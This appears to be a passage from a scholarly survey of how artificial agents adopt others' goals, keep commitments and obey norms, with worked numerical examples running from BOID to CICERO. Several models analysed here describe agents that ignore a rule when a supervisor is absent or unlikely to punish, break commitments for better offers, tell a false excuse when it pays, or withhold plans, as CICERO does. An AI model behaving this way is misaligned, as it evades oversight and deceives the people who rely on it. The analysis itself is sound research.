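Cohen and Levesque's relative goals tie an intention to a stated reason. In the parcel example, the helper has two reasons for opening the door: the partner wants to get its trolley through and will probably carry the parcel onward in return. Opening the door lowers the helper's utility by 3 in total. Suppose the helper has already lost 0.5 of this when it gets some news.

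The helper should stop if it learns that someone has cancelled the partner's delivery and the partner will stay where it is. Stopping saves the remaining 2.5, and the helper doesn't have to wait for the lift because the partner no longer needs it.

If the partner still wants to get through but cannot take the parcel, the decision is closer. Finishing the job takes another 2.5. Leaving means that the partner takes the lift, which loses the helper 2. The helper does slightly better to leave, but if it had already spent 2 on the door, it would do better to finish, because only 1 would remain. With $k$ already spent, finishing is better if

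$$3-k<2,\quad\text{or}\quad k>1$$

The helper cannot recover the effort it has already spent, so that effort is a reason to continue only because it leaves less work to do.

So a helper that learns it will get nothing in return may drop its intention and then form a new one to do the same thing in order to keep the partner out of the lift. The new intention ends under different conditions: the helper can leave if a second lift comes into service, which was irrelevant to the old intention. A helper that had opened the door purely for the partner's sake would carry on even if it got nothing in return and a second lift came into service.

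The designer therefore needs to record the right reason. If the helper's only recorded reason is that the partner wants the door opened, it will keep working after the partner has refused to take the parcel, even when it would do better to leave.

### Recalculating or persisting

An agent that records the reasons for its plan can check them instead of rerunning its planner after every small movement to see whether the best plan has changed. Suppose each run takes enough time to lower the helper's utility by 0.1. Running the planner ten times while opening the door would then lower it by 1. News that the partner won't carry the parcel can save the helper at most 1, and only if it arrives at the very start. If there is a 10% chance of such news, the ten runs gain the helper at most 0.1 on average. Looking up whether the partner still intends to take the parcel requires far less computation.

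Constant recalculation can also make the helper waver. Before it starts, opening the door is the better plan if the probability that the partner will carry the parcel is above about 28%. Say the helper estimates 30% and starts towards the door. Its estimate then falls to 20% when the partner turns its camera away, and rises to 35% when the camera turns back. If the helper recalculates each time, it sets off for the lift and then returns. The two plans were almost equally good, but going back and forth is worse than either.

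A persistent helper avoids this, though it may miss opportunities unrelated to its reason for helping. Another robot might offer to take the parcel upstairs at once. The partner would still want the door opened and be willing to carry the parcel, so neither of the recorded reasons would change. Boella and Damiano's agent would also miss the offer, because it looks for alternatives only when the value of its current plan changes significantly. To catch such cases, the designer needs something like Bratman's filter override, a list of events important enough to make the agent reconsider its plan.

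### Priorities among beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

So far, the helper has settled conflicts by comparing values. The BOID architecture instead uses priorities among four kinds of rules, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes the original architecture and extends it.

Each rule has the form "if $a$, then normally $b$". The agent starts with what it observes and applies the highest-priority rule whose condition is met. It accepts the conclusion, then looks for the next rule, skipping any whose conclusion contradicts what it has already accepted, so earlier rules can block later ones.

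Suppose the repair robot has an obligation rule, "if a robot asks for help at a door, open it", and a desire rule, "if a repair is due by noon, drive on". It cannot do both. A *social* agent applies obligations before desires, so it opens the door, which blocks driving on. A *selfish* agent applies desires first and drives on. If the robot already intends to go straight to the lift, and it applies intentions before obligations and desires, it keeps to that plan whether it is social or selfish. An agent usually applies beliefs before all of these, so that it does not plan to go through a door it believes is locked.

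The method needs no utilities but, like De Giacomo and Lespérance's relational styles, it ignores how much is at stake. Designers can give particular rules their own priorities, such as ranking urgent repairs above requests at doors, but they have to anticipate such cases.

Pandžić and colleagues object that the original architecture leaves out the reasoning behind the priorities. In their example, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The rules "if you promised, go to the meeting" and "if a child is drowning, help" conflict. A designer can rank helping higher, but the agent then has no account of why helping matters more.

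Their version, BOID\*, adds rules that start from a future purpose: "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet your friend". This is *abductive* reasoning, which works back from a result to something that would lead to it. The agent ranks saving a life above keeping promises. It then adds an intention to help if a child is drowning, and reduces the priority of its intention to meet the friend to zero. If it instead came to believe that a necessary condition for an intention could not hold, it would remove the intention altogether.

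Keeping purposes apart from facts also prevents a form of wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if the café stocks it. If the agent applies both the desire and the belief as forward rules, it moves from "I will have decaf" to "decaf is available", and so concludes that the café has decaf because it wants some. The BOID\* agent forms only a conditional intention to have decaf if it is available. The repair robot could likewise intend to open the door if the partner has room for the parcel, without concluding that the partner has room.

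Working back from a purpose can lead even a selfish agent to help. To get the parcel upstairs, the repair robot could open the door so that the partner carries it. However, the robot must already have a rule connecting the open door with the partner carrying the parcel. Unlike the anticipatory planner, BOID\* does not work out what the partner would prefer to do. The designer also still ranks the purposes, so the agent can now give a reason for helping the child but not for valuing a life above a promise.

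### Intending that a partner succeed

An agent that has adopted a goal often plays only a small part in achieving it. The repair robot can open the door, but the delivery robot has to push the trolley. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, the main statement of their SharedPlans theory, Grosz and Kraus (1996) therefore distinguish *intending to* do something from *intending that* something be the case.

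The main example is a dinner for which Kate is making an appetiser, Dan is making lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Kate intends to make the appetiser, which commits her to working out how to do it and eventually to doing it. She can intend to do only what she herself will do and believes she can do. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagne. This stops her from adopting intentions that conflict with his success, but does not commit her to cooking any of the lasagne. If they both need the same pan at the same time, Kate has to take this into account when she plans her own dish. Her intention that Dan succeed may also lead her to help him or tell him how she is getting on.

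Kate may at first have only a *potential intention* to do something, meaning that she would like to do it but has not yet checked it against her other intentions. If she decides on mushroom puffs, her recipe search will turn up steps such as chopping and frying. Each step begins as a potential intention and becomes a full one only after she has considered whether it fits with her other intentions. Similarly, once the repair robot has weakly adopted the trolley goal and found that it could open the door, it has a potential intention to do so. An agent can also have potential intentions about another agent's success, which come from the need to make partners' plans fit together.

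Grosz and Kraus hold that an agent can intend that something happen without intending to bring it about, because it may not know how or may be unable to. Paglieri and Castelfranchi argue instead that every intention that something be the case comes with an intention to do something towards it, even if the agent hasn't yet decided what. The two views are closer than they look, since leaving Dan the pan might count as doing something. But Grosz and Kraus's version seems more natural for a helper whose partner may need nothing further. After opening the door, the repair robot can intend that the trolley get through without looking for something else to do. If the trolley jams, the robot may then form an intention to push it.

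Their requirement that an agent believe it will succeed is harder to defend, as they acknowledge. A robot may reasonably intend to open a stiff door when it is only 70% sure it can. They would have preferred to require a sufficiently high probability of success, but had found no suitable computational model.

### When a better offer arrives

Kate may intend that the dinner succeed and still receive a better invitation for the evening. *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) studies how agents should handle such conflicts between a commitment to a group and a new opportunity. Its simulation system, SPIRE, lets agents *default*, or break a commitment, but defaulting affects their later income.

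In the standard set-up, 60 agents worked together for 52 weeks. A central scheduler assigned 2,000 tasks a week, worth 5 to 100 each. Randomly chosen agents also received 600 outside offers a week, worth 100 to 195 each. To accept one, an agent had to default on a task. If another agent was free at that time, it took over the task and earned the income. Otherwise nobody did the task. Every default caused the group a loss, which was larger when there was no replacement, and all members shared it equally.

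The researchers compared two penalties. Under the *ranking* policy, an agent's score $s$ for the next week was

$$s(w+1)=0.5\,s(w)-d-5D$$

where $d$ is the number of defaults with a replacement this week and $D$ is the number without one. An agent that starts at 0 and defaults twice with a replacement and once without falls to $-7$. After a week without defaults, it recovers to $-3.5$. The scheduler gave the ten most valuable tasks to the agent with the highest score, the next ten to the runner-up and so on, then distributed the remaining tasks at random.

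Under the *discount* policy, all tasks were random, but agents with a poor record earned less from ten of them. A few defaults made little difference to this income, but frequent defaults reduced it sharply. A smaller part of the discount depended on the reputation of the whole group.

When an agent received an offer, it compared its present and future income from accepting and from refusing. If it expected defaulting to change next week's income by $F$, it valued that change over all future weeks at $F\delta/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ measured how much it cared about the future. Some agents also had a sense of their own reliability, which Glass and Grosz (2003) had introduced as "brownie points". An agent gained points by turning down an offer and lost them by defaulting, though it lost fewer if the task was minor or the offer was very good. Nobody else could see the points, and they did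 not affect the tasks it received.

The agent combined income and points by dividing each by the higher of its two possible values and giving the points a weight $w$. Suppose accepting an offer leaves an agent with an income of 100 and 8 points, and refusing leaves it with 90 and 10. It accepts if

$$(1-w)+0.8w>0.9(1-w)+w,\quad\text{or}\quad w<\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The researchers first gave all the agents the same settings and looked for those that led to the highest average income, then varied the number of offers:

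| | Ranking policy | Discount policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for brownie points | 10% | 0 |
| Best value of $\delta$ | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Offers with no replacement available (600 a week) | 5% | 2% |
| Offers with no replacement available (1,500 a week) | 48% | 6% |

Under the ranking policy, agents with lower settings defaulted so often that the group's losses outweighed the extra income, while agents with higher settings turned down too many good offers. The agents did best when they could break most of their commitments for a sufficiently good offer, which is evidence against making an intention too persistent.

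Under the discount policy, an agent could predict the result of a default more easily because it did not have to guess how its colleagues would behave. These agents defaulted less, and the group earned more from its tasks. Individual agents earned somewhat less overall, partly because the simulation discarded the income they lost through discounts. They also adjusted better as offers became more common. Under the ranking policy, average income fell once there were 1,000 offers a week, because replacements were running out.

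In mixed groups, responsible agents did slightly worse than irresponsible ones, although Grosz and colleagues had expected them to do better. Under the ranking policy, agents without brownie points earned more than colleagues who had them, but a group in which no agent had brownie points earned less than one in which every agent did. The irresponsible agents kept all the income from their outside offers but passed most of the resulting losses on to the others. Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers have little reason to build irresponsible agents, because the advantage was small. But a designer who cared only about their own agent would still take the extra income.

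These results depend on the simulation's setup. Every agent could do every task, each task needed only one agent, and the best settings changed with the number of offers. Making the defaulting agent bear the group's entire loss would have practically ended defaults, but would also have lowered individual incomes considerably. Grosz and colleagues also cite work by Teague and Sonenberg in which fixed penalties for withdrawing discouraged agents from taking on joint tasks. Similarly, if the repair robot could never leave the heavy door once it had started to help, it would have good reason not to start.

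### Planning on a promise

The penalties in SPIRE influence what an agent does about its own commitments. A partner that knows about a commitment can also build its plans on it. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2015), in *Social Continual Planning in Open Multiagent Systems*, do this with *social commitments*, which they write as

$$C(\text{debtor},\ \text{creditor},\ s,\ u)$$

In a social commitment, the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about $u$ if $s$ happens. In the parcel example, the partner could be the debtor and the helper the creditor, with $s$ standing for "the door is open" and $u$ for "the parcel is in the laboratory". A social commitment is a public record about observable events, which all the agents in the system can see, whereas an intention is part of an agent's mind.

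At first the commitment is *conditional*. When the helper opens the door, the commitment becomes *detached*, and the partner must now deliver the parcel. Once the parcel is in the laboratory, the commitment is *satisfied*. The partner may cancel without fault while the commitment is conditional, but cancelling after the door is open *violates* it. The helper can release the partner at any time.

Baldoni and colleagues connect commitments to goals with rules that an ordinary planner can use. An agent that cannot achieve a goal alone can offer a commitment to attract help. Creating this offer is an action in its plan, like driving or loading. When one of its own commitments becomes detached, the agent adopts the promised result as a new goal. If it no longer has the goal for which it made an offer, it withdraws the offer.

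Micalizio, Baroglio and Baldoni (2014), in *Multiagent Planning as an Emerging Behavior in Agent Societies*, work through the example of a parcel travelling from Oklahoma City to Bertinoro, in Italy:

1. AmericanTrucks has the parcel but operates only in North America. EuropeanTrucks commits to deliver it to Bertinoro if it reaches Rome, and AmericanTrucks commits to pay $100 on delivery.
2. AmericanTrucks now needs to get the parcel to Rome. An airline, BlueVector, commits to fly it there from New York, and AmericanTrucks commits to pay $500 when it arrives.
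3. AmericanTrucks drives the parcel to New York, which detaches BlueVector's commitment.
4. BlueVector flies the parcel to Rome. AmericanTrucks now owes $500 and EuropeanTrucks owes the delivery.
5. AmericanTrucks pays BlueVector. EuropeanTrucks drives the parcel to Bertinoro and receives its $100.

None of the companies planned the whole journey, and they did not need to inspect each other's beliefs or use the same planning program. AmericanTrucks did not have to predict what an airline would do with a parcel that turned up in New York, because it could rely on the commitment.

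A commitment from the partner could change the helper's decision at the heavy door. Suppose the helper doesn't know whether the partner gets credit for parcels and sees only a 20% chance that the partner will take this one. Opening the door is then worth $5+0.2\times3.6=5.72$ and driving on is worth 6, so the helper drives on. If the partner commits to taking the parcel and the helper considers this 90% reliable, opening the door is worth $5+0.9\times3.6=8.24$, so the helper opens it. The helper can also make its intention relative to the commitment. If the partner cancels while the door is still shut, the helper will see this and can reconsider at once.

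The helper still has to decide how reliable the commitment is. Micalizio and colleagues say that an honest agent takes on the result it has promised, and ask whether all agents are honest. A partner that would gain by breaking its promise will keep it only if breaking it would also bring a larger loss. Others can impose this loss on the basis of the public record, for example through a lower score with the scheduler that hands out deliveries. Without such a consequence, the helper must again predict what the partner will prefer once the door is open.

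The two robots also need to word the commitment carefully, because whether the partner keeps it depends on what happens in the world, not on how hard the partner tries. The laboratory is locked one time in ten, and a partner that has promised to put the parcel inside will then break its commitment through no fault of its own. It would do better to promise only to take the parcel to the laboratory door.

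## Answering requests and obeying norms: three worked models

When the delivery robot asked for help at the heavy door, it had two goals, to get the door opened and to get an answer. A repair robot that drives on in silence satisfies neither, although answering would take only a second or two. People who turn down a request usually answer, and often give a reason, even to a stranger.

The Turin group explained this through anticipatory planning, in which the person asked predicts that silence will give offence and prefers to avoid that. The group applied the same mechanism to a medic who has to give a report in front of a child's mother, and to agents deciding whether to obey a rule.

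### Why people answer strangers

Boella and colleagues start from three short exchanges. A customer asks for Marlboros, and the shopkeeper says they have run out. Someone asks the time, and the other person says his watch is broken. Someone asks for money for drink, and the other person says he won't give him a dime. Each person who asks gets a reply, but not what they asked for. A shared goal cannot explain the replies, because these people don't have one.

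Traum and Allen, in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994), explained such replies by adding obligation to the usual attitudes of belief, goal and intention. In their view, a question obliges the hearer to answer, even if the hearer shares no goal with the speaker. Boella and colleagues agree that something obliges the hearer to respond, if only to refuse, but they want to explain this obligation by the hearer's goals and intentions, without adding a new attitude.

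Their explanation comes largely from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that whatever people do in a conversation reflects on their own character and shows what they think of their listeners. People therefore protect each other's *face*, which is their claim to good character and social worth. A request puts face at risk because it makes a demand on somebody, so people soften it with phrases like "Can you tell me the time?" A hearer who accepts shows that the demand was no trouble. A refusal may insult the person who asked, and the hearer then needs to cancel the insult.

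Goffman also wrote of "free goods", such as paying attention to somebody who speaks to you, which take so little effort that people can hardly refuse them without giving offence. Boella and colleagues explain the offence by what the partner infers from the refusal. A lot of effort would explain a refusal, but if the request would have taken almost none, the likeliest explanation is that the helper has something against the partner. So it is easier to refuse somebody money than to refuse to tell them the time.

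In this model, not giving offence is a social preference, not a goal. The helper makes plans for other purposes and counts any offence it predicts against the plan that would cause it. Boella and colleagues quote Goffman's remark that keeping face is ordinarily "a condition of interaction, not its objective".

In the shopkeeper's case, a helper can find several goals in one request. The customer wants to buy cigarettes. He also wants to know whether the shopkeeper is willing to sell them, whether the sale has gone through, and whether she has understood him. If he didn't know this last thing, he would have to repeat the question. The shopkeeper has no Marlboros, so she can't achieve the first goal, but she can still achieve the others by speaking.

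She also has to decide how much to say. A bare "No" is ambiguous, because the customer might think she has Marlboros but does not want to sell them to him. "We ran out" takes a little longer to say and rules this out.

### The broken watch

Boella and colleagues worked out the second exchange in numbers. The helper is in the middle of a task of its own when the partner asks the time, and its watch is broken. It can ignore the question and carry on, or say "No. My watch is broken" and then carry on. Its utility is

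$$U_x=10\,(\text{resources left})-5\,(\text{time})-8\,(\text{offence})+100\,(\text{own task done})$$

The helper starts with 50 units of resources. Its own task uses 5 units of resources and 5 of time, and the explanation uses 3 of each. The partner's reaction takes up 1 more unit of time. If the helper explains, the partner takes no offence, and the result is worth

$$10\times42-5\times9-8\times0+100=475$$

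If the helper ignores the question and the partner's offence is $o$, the result is worth

$$10\times45-5\times6-8o+100=520-8o$$

Staying silent saves the helper 45, so explaining is the better choice only if $o$ is more than 45/8, or about 5.6.

Boella and colleagues print different utilities, 448 for explaining and 387 for ignoring, as does Boella's doctoral thesis of the same year. These figures do not follow from the formula and weights above. The accompanying diagram also shows an offence of only 1, which makes ignoring the question worth 512. The helper should then stay silent, which is the opposite of what the example is meant to show.

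The offence in the diagram also conflicts with the rule that Boella and colleagues give for the partner's reaction:

$$\text{offence}=20\times[\text{no reply}]+\frac{10}{\text{cost}}\times[\text{refusal without a reason}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its description applies and 0 if it does not, and both descriptions apply to silence. The cost of the action the partner asked for is twice the resources it uses plus the time it takes. Telling the time uses 2 units of resources and 1 of time, so its cost is 5. The offence caused by silence is therefore $20+10/5=22$, and ignoring the question is worth 344.

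In the thesis, this rule uses the weights 10 and 5 from the utility function instead of 20 and 10. The offence is then 11, and ignoring the question is worth 432. With either set of weights, explaining is better than silence, as intended.

The printed figures probably come from a mix-up. If time has a weight of 8 and offence a weight of 5, instead of the other way round, explaining is worth exactly 448. Ignoring the question is then worth 387 if the offence is 23. (The reaction rule gives about 23 if one uses the cost of saying "No", which is 3, instead of the cost of telling the time.)

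So the errors in print do not affect the argument against silence, as long as the offence is calculated from the rule and not taken from the diagram. The diagram compares only two plans, but the helper could also just say "No", which uses 1 unit of resources and 1 of time. The partner may take this as an unjustified refusal, with an offence of $10/5=2$. The table below compares all the replies using the stated weights. The last row is for a helper whose watch works.

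| Reply | Resources left | Time | Offence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 45 | 6 | 22 | 344 |
| "No" | 44 | 7 | 2 | 489 |
| "No. My watch is broken" | 42 | 9 | 0 | 475 |
| Telling the time | 43 | 7 | 0 | 495 |

With a broken watch, the best reply is therefore "No" without an explanation. The example supports answering but not explaining, although the explanation is what made the exchange interesting. "No" is still the best reply if the weights of time and offence are swapped.

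A stronger preference for not offending does help. If the weight of offence is $w$ instead of 8, a bare "No" is worth $505-2w$. The explanation stays at 475, so it is better when $w$ is more than 15. The reply therefore depends on how much the helper minds giving offence:

| Weight of offence | Best reply if the watch is broken | Best reply if the watch works |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Silence | Silence |
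| 0.75 to 5 | "No" | "No" |
| 5 to 15 | "No" | Telling the time |
| Above 15 | "No. My watch is broken" | Telling the time |

This fits the claim by Boella and colleagues that a helper becomes more cooperative as its preference for not offending grows. They wrote a prototype to check that the approach was feasible and chose the weights by hand. They did not test this model, or the two that follow, on people. The example therefore shows that predicted offence can produce a polite refusal, but not that people weigh offence this way or that 15 is a realistic weight.

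### When a refusal needs no excuse

The reaction rule also covers the request for money. Suppose handing over the money has a cost of 50 by the rule's measure. Refusing without a reason then causes an offence of only $10/50=0.2$, compared with 2 for refusing to tell the time. With an offence weight of 20, a bare refusal is worth 501 and a refusal with an excuse is worth 475. The helper therefore gives an excuse when refusing to tell the time but not when refusing the money. Silence adds 20 to the offence in both cases, so a helper who won't give the money does better to say so than to stay silent.

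Boella and colleagues add that a helper will ignore the question if its own goals matter much more to it than the partner's feelings, for example if it is about to miss a train. In their example, though, raising the value of the helper's own task would not change its choice, because the helper completes the task whatever it replies and every plan gains the same value. The model would have to represent a hurry as a higher weight on time, or as a risk that replying will make the task fail. With the other weights unchanged, silence becomes better than a quick "No" once the weight of time is above 150, thirty times its original value.

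The planner would use a false excuse, like any other false message, if the predicted reaction made it worthwhile. In the example, a helper with a working watch has no reason to lie, because telling the time takes less effort than claiming the watch is broken. If the request were more demanding and the partner took offence easily, a false excuse could be the best plan. A designer who wanted an honest agent would have to make lying count against a plan, even when nobody would discover the lie.

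### A medic in front of a mother

In the second model, a medic has to report on a child's condition to someone else while the child's mother is present. Although the report isn't for the mother, it might upset her, so the planner treats her like any other partner. It predicts her reaction to each possible report and lowers the report's value if it would upset her.

This preference changes which report the medic chooses only when the medic lacks confidence. Even then, the two options score nearly the same, at 0.76 and 0.72.

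A calculation with made-up figures shows how confidence can make this difference. Suppose the medic can report plainly or in softer words. Plain words are more useful if the diagnosis is right, so their value depends on how sure the medic is. The plain report also upsets the mother, which the softer one does not, and this lowers its value by 10.

| | Plain report | Softer report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
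| Confident, mother's feelings ignored | 90 | 70 | Plain |
| Confident, mother's feelings included | 80 | 70 | Plain |
| Unsure, mother's feelings ignored | 75 | 70 | Plain |
| Unsure, mother's feelings included | 65 | 70 | Softer |

The mother's distress lowers the value of the plain report by the same amount in both cases, but changes the choice only when the plain report would otherwise be less than 10 ahead. In general, a social preference $w$ for avoiding harm $h$ changes the helper's choice only if $wh$ is larger than the harmful plan's lead.

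So an observer cannot conclude from a plain report that the medic doesn't care about the mother. She may matter to the medic, but not enough to outweigh the usefulness of the report. To find out, the observer would need a case where the options are nearly equal. Such cases are also the most sensitive to the designer's choice of weights. With a gap of 0.04 between the medic's two options, a small change in the weight of the mother's feelings could reverse the result.

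Softening the medic's report to spare the mother may give less information to the person who needs it, whereas explaining about the watch gives the partner more information than a bare "No". The planner can balance sparing the mother against informing that person only if the utility function includes the loss of information; otherwise the medic's reports would be too soft to be useful.

### Obeying a rule because of what would follow

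In the third model, the partner is an authority, and the reaction the helper predicts is punishment. The helper is obliged to do something because the authority wants it done and may react to a violation. To decide whether to comply, the helper simulates the authority much as it simulated the partner at the heavy door.

Suppose the building has a rule that robots must close the heavy door behind them. Closing it lowers the repair robot's utility by 4. A supervisor notices an open door 30% of the time and then always imposes a penalty worth 10. The expected loss is

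$$0.3\times10=3$$

This is less than 4, so the robot leaves the door open. It would close the door if the supervisor noticed more than 40% of violations, or if the penalty were more than about 13.3.

The penalty is certain here once the supervisor notices. A more realistic supervisor decides whether to punish, and the helper has to predict that decision as well. If $d$ is the probability of detection, $r$ the probability of punishment after detection, $s$ the penalty and $c$ the loss from complying, the helper complies when

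$$d\,r\,s>c$$

If the supervisor let one violation in four pass, the expected loss would fall from 3 to 2.25. Punishing also takes effort. If reporting the robot is more trouble than it is worth, the supervisor will do nothing about an open door, and a robot that predicts this can ignore the rule even if cameras record every violation. The supervisor acts last, so the rule has the same weakness as the promises and threats discussed earlier. A supervisor who expects to deal with the same robot every day has more reason to punish it, because punishment may make the robot close the door in future.

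Taking offence also works much like a punishment, but detection is practically certain without a camera because people always know when their question goes unanswered. In the watch example, silence saves the helper 45, but the resulting offence lowers its utility by $8\times22=176$. On these figures, the custom of answering questions is much less likely to be broken than the rule about the door. It also takes very little effort to follow.

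### Is a norm only a price?

In the door model, the repair robot treats an obligation as a fee it can choose to pay. If a charge of 3 for leaving the door open replaced the rule, the robot's calculation would be the same, and it would still leave the door open. But the supervisor would see a difference. A robot that pays the charge has done all that anyone asked of it, whereas under the rule the supervisor wants the door closed and would not be satisfied by a series of paid penalties.

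In the model, the obligation also disappears when nobody can detect a violation. If the supervisor goes home at six, the expected penalty after six is zero, and the robot has no reason to close the door. Most people would say that the rule still applies in the evening and that the robot is breaking it. Similarly, Castelfranchi's bus passenger would wrong the woman by keeping her seat, even if she was too shy to complain.

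Boella and colleagues defend their approach for conversation, but their arguments also apply to rules. They argue that it gives all of an agent's behaviour the same source of motivation. A theory that starts from obligations has to add a new attitude, which seems redundant when people are already cooperating and their intentions explain what they say. Speakers also have less to learn in the Turin account, because they need to know only what offends people, which also explains why they make requests indirectly, rather than the norms of conversation that Traum and Allen's account requires.

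Boella and colleagues also reply that agents need not go through the whole calculation every time. They accept that reducing obligations to goals and predictions makes the reasoning more complex. But they offer the reduction as an explanation of the behaviour, and allow that an agent may store the result as a shorter rule, such as "answer when somebody asks you something". They quote the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who hold that conventions have a rational basis too. A robot that had stored such a rule might close the door in the evening without thinking about the supervisor.

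The helper's utility function can include more than penalties. Suppose an open door makes the delivery robot lose 5, and the repair robot gives this loss a weight of 0.25. Leaving the door open then has an expected loss of $3+0.25\times5=4.25$, which is more than 4, so the repair robot closes the door. With a weight of 0.8 or more, it would do so even after six. The model therefore does not imply that agents obey only out of fear. But the robot's added reason for closing the door is to protect its colleague, and if it saw no purpose in the rule, only the penalties would give it a reason to obey.

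The alternative is to treat obligation separately. *Autonomous Norm-Acceptance* (Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, 1998) does this by distinguishing accepting a norm from complying with it, as does Castelfranchi's later work. In line with the autonomy principle, accepting the norm must serve one of the agent's own goals, but that goal need not be to avoid a penalty. Boella and colleagues consider their own account consistent with this work, so the two approaches are closer than the argument about prices suggests.

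They are also close on violation. Traum and Allen's obligations bind an agent less tightly than its intentions do, so the agent can break them. Traum wrote in 1999 that an agent may choose to violate social rules that conflict directly with its own goals, and perhaps suffer the consequences. Both sides therefore weigh obligations against other things. One can express their disagreement as a single extra term $k$, the weight the agent gives to the obligation itself:

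$$d\,r\,s+k>c$$

In the Turin model, $k$ is zero. In the door example, any value above 1 makes the robot comply during the day, and any value above 4 makes it comply at night too. But a large enough inconvenience can still outweigh $k$, so adding it does not fully answer the objection about prices. Only an agent that ranks obligations above its desires, as a social agent does in BOID, avoids the objection completely, and such an agent obeys however much is at stake.

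The two accounts make different predictions when the partner cannot take offence. Suppose a recorded voice in the lift asks passengers which floor they want, and one passenger has already pressed the button. On the Turin account, a passenger who reasons it out stays silent because the recording will not react. On the account that questions oblige people to answer, the passenger has some reason to reply even to the recording. The Turin group could attribute a reply to habit, though, so the test can count only against the obligation account.

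A partner who takes offence very easily provides a better test. Suppose someone regularly asks a colleague to do his filing and sulks for days when she refuses, however politely she explains. In the Turin model, the predicted sulking gives her a reason to do the filing, and the worse the sulking, the stronger the reason. On an account based on obligations, she can owe him an answer without owing him the work. The Turin model explains well why she might still give in to keep the peace, but less well why she would feel that he had no right to expect it.

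## Goal adoption and anticipation in language-model agents

A designer must specify the helper's goals, the partner's possible reactions and the weight of an offence before the Turin models can run. A *large language model* is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can answer a request in ordinary words without such specifications. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly passes text to such a model and carries out the actions named in its output.

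### What plays each part

Suppose a language model controls the repair robot. The designer has instructed it to deliver the parcel, and the delivery robot then sends a message asking it to open the heavy door. The program adds the message to the model's *context*, the text the model takes in each time it produces output. The model might write that the delivery robot will probably carry the parcel in return, then write a plan to open the door, and then give the command to turn towards it.

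| Part | In the earlier agents | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| The helper's own goals | A utility function or a list of goals | Instructions in the context, and tendencies from training |
| The partner's goal | An event for the agent to consider | A message in the context, or a guess that the model writes down |
| The prediction of the partner | A simulation based on a partner model | Generated text, or the output of a separate planner |
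| The intention | An entry in a store of its own | A plan in the context or in a memory file, or a habit from training |

The designer's instructions and the partner's request reach the model as parts of the same text. Designers can label who wrote what and train the model to give some senders priority. But unless they add a separate deliberation step, the model may commit to the partner's goal without first considering it. Weak and strong adoption can then happen in one sentence, such as "I'll get the door."

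The intention is also easier to lose than in a belief-desire-intention program, which keeps an intention until one of its rules removes it. A language model computes each new piece of output from its context and its *weights*, the numbers set in training. If the program running the model deletes the plan from the context to make room, the model has to choose again and may choose differently. If somebody pastes the plan into another robot's context, that robot may carry it out without having chosen it.

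### CICERO: a planner that talks

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO, a program by Meta that uses a separate planner to make predictions. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map. Each turn, they negotiate in private pairs, then all move at once. Players need each other's help because one player's unit can support another's, but their promises are not binding.

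CICERO predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, and chooses the move that does best against these predictions. It then writes messages that fit an "intent", which here means a set of planned actions for CICERO and the player it is talking to. Its language model learned from about 40,000 human games with dialogue.

To predict a player, CICERO combines what people usually do after such a conversation with what would benefit that player. In simplified notation, the probability that the partner $y$ takes action $a$ is

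$$\pi_y(a)\;\propto\;\tau_y(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q_y(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $\tau_y(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under a model that imitates human players, and $Q_y(a)$ is the action's value to the partner. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the prediction closer to how humans play.

This gives promises some weight. Take the earlier partner that promised to carry a parcel, although keeping the promise was worth 4 to it and breaking it 6. The Turin planner expects it to break its word. Suppose, however, that people who make such promises keep them 90% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the chance that the partner carries the parcel is

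$$\frac{0.9\,e^{4}}{0.9\,e^{4}+0.1\,e^{6}}\approx 55\%$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ it is only 14%. Opening the door is the better plan only above about 28%, so the helper opens the door in the first case and drives on in the second. In Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once, each player's best move depends on the others' moves, so CICERO repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

CICERO also accounts for what each player has been told. If it plans an attack with an ally, it predicts the victim's move assuming the victim does not know about the plan. When it writes to an ally, it proposes whichever of the ally's likely moves is best for CICERO. It describes its own planned move honestly, but a filter blocks messages that would lower its expected result, such as one revealing a coming attack to a neighbour.

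In one example, CICERO plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts with 85% probability that the English fleet will withdraw, and it withdraws its own. If England responds with hostility, CICERO expects an attack and attacks first. If England instead asks it to move two armies away from the coast as well as the fleet, CICERO meets only the part of the request that suits it. It withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

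Meta entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league, where the other players did not know they were playing with a program. It scored an average of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Experts reviewed messages from 126 situations and judged 93% of CICERO's messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

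The games allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have hidden some of CICERO's mistakes. CICERO planned its conversations only for the current turn, without considering how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and it could not plan to ask a question. Its success therefore shows that an agent can do well in fast games by predicting one round of moves and basing its messages on that prediction.

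### Predictions in ordinary language

CICERO needed a planner built for Diplomacy and a large collection of human games. Later agents instead use a general-purpose language model to make the predictions in words. *ProAgent* (2023) does this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share the work of making and serving soup. Its evaluation covered 36 pairings, in five kitchens, among ProAgent and five agents that had learned the game by practising with copies of themselves or with groups of other agents.

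ProAgent infers what its teammate is about to do from the current state of the kitchen. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses a version of ProAgent as a baseline in a burrito-making kitchen. The prompt states that the teammate cannot communicate and instructs the model to infer the teammate's intent from its position, held object and nearby stations. These clues can be ambiguous. A teammate holding rice could be making a steak burrito or a mushroom burrito, since both need rice. Knowing which orders the teammate had filled before might resolve the ambiguity.

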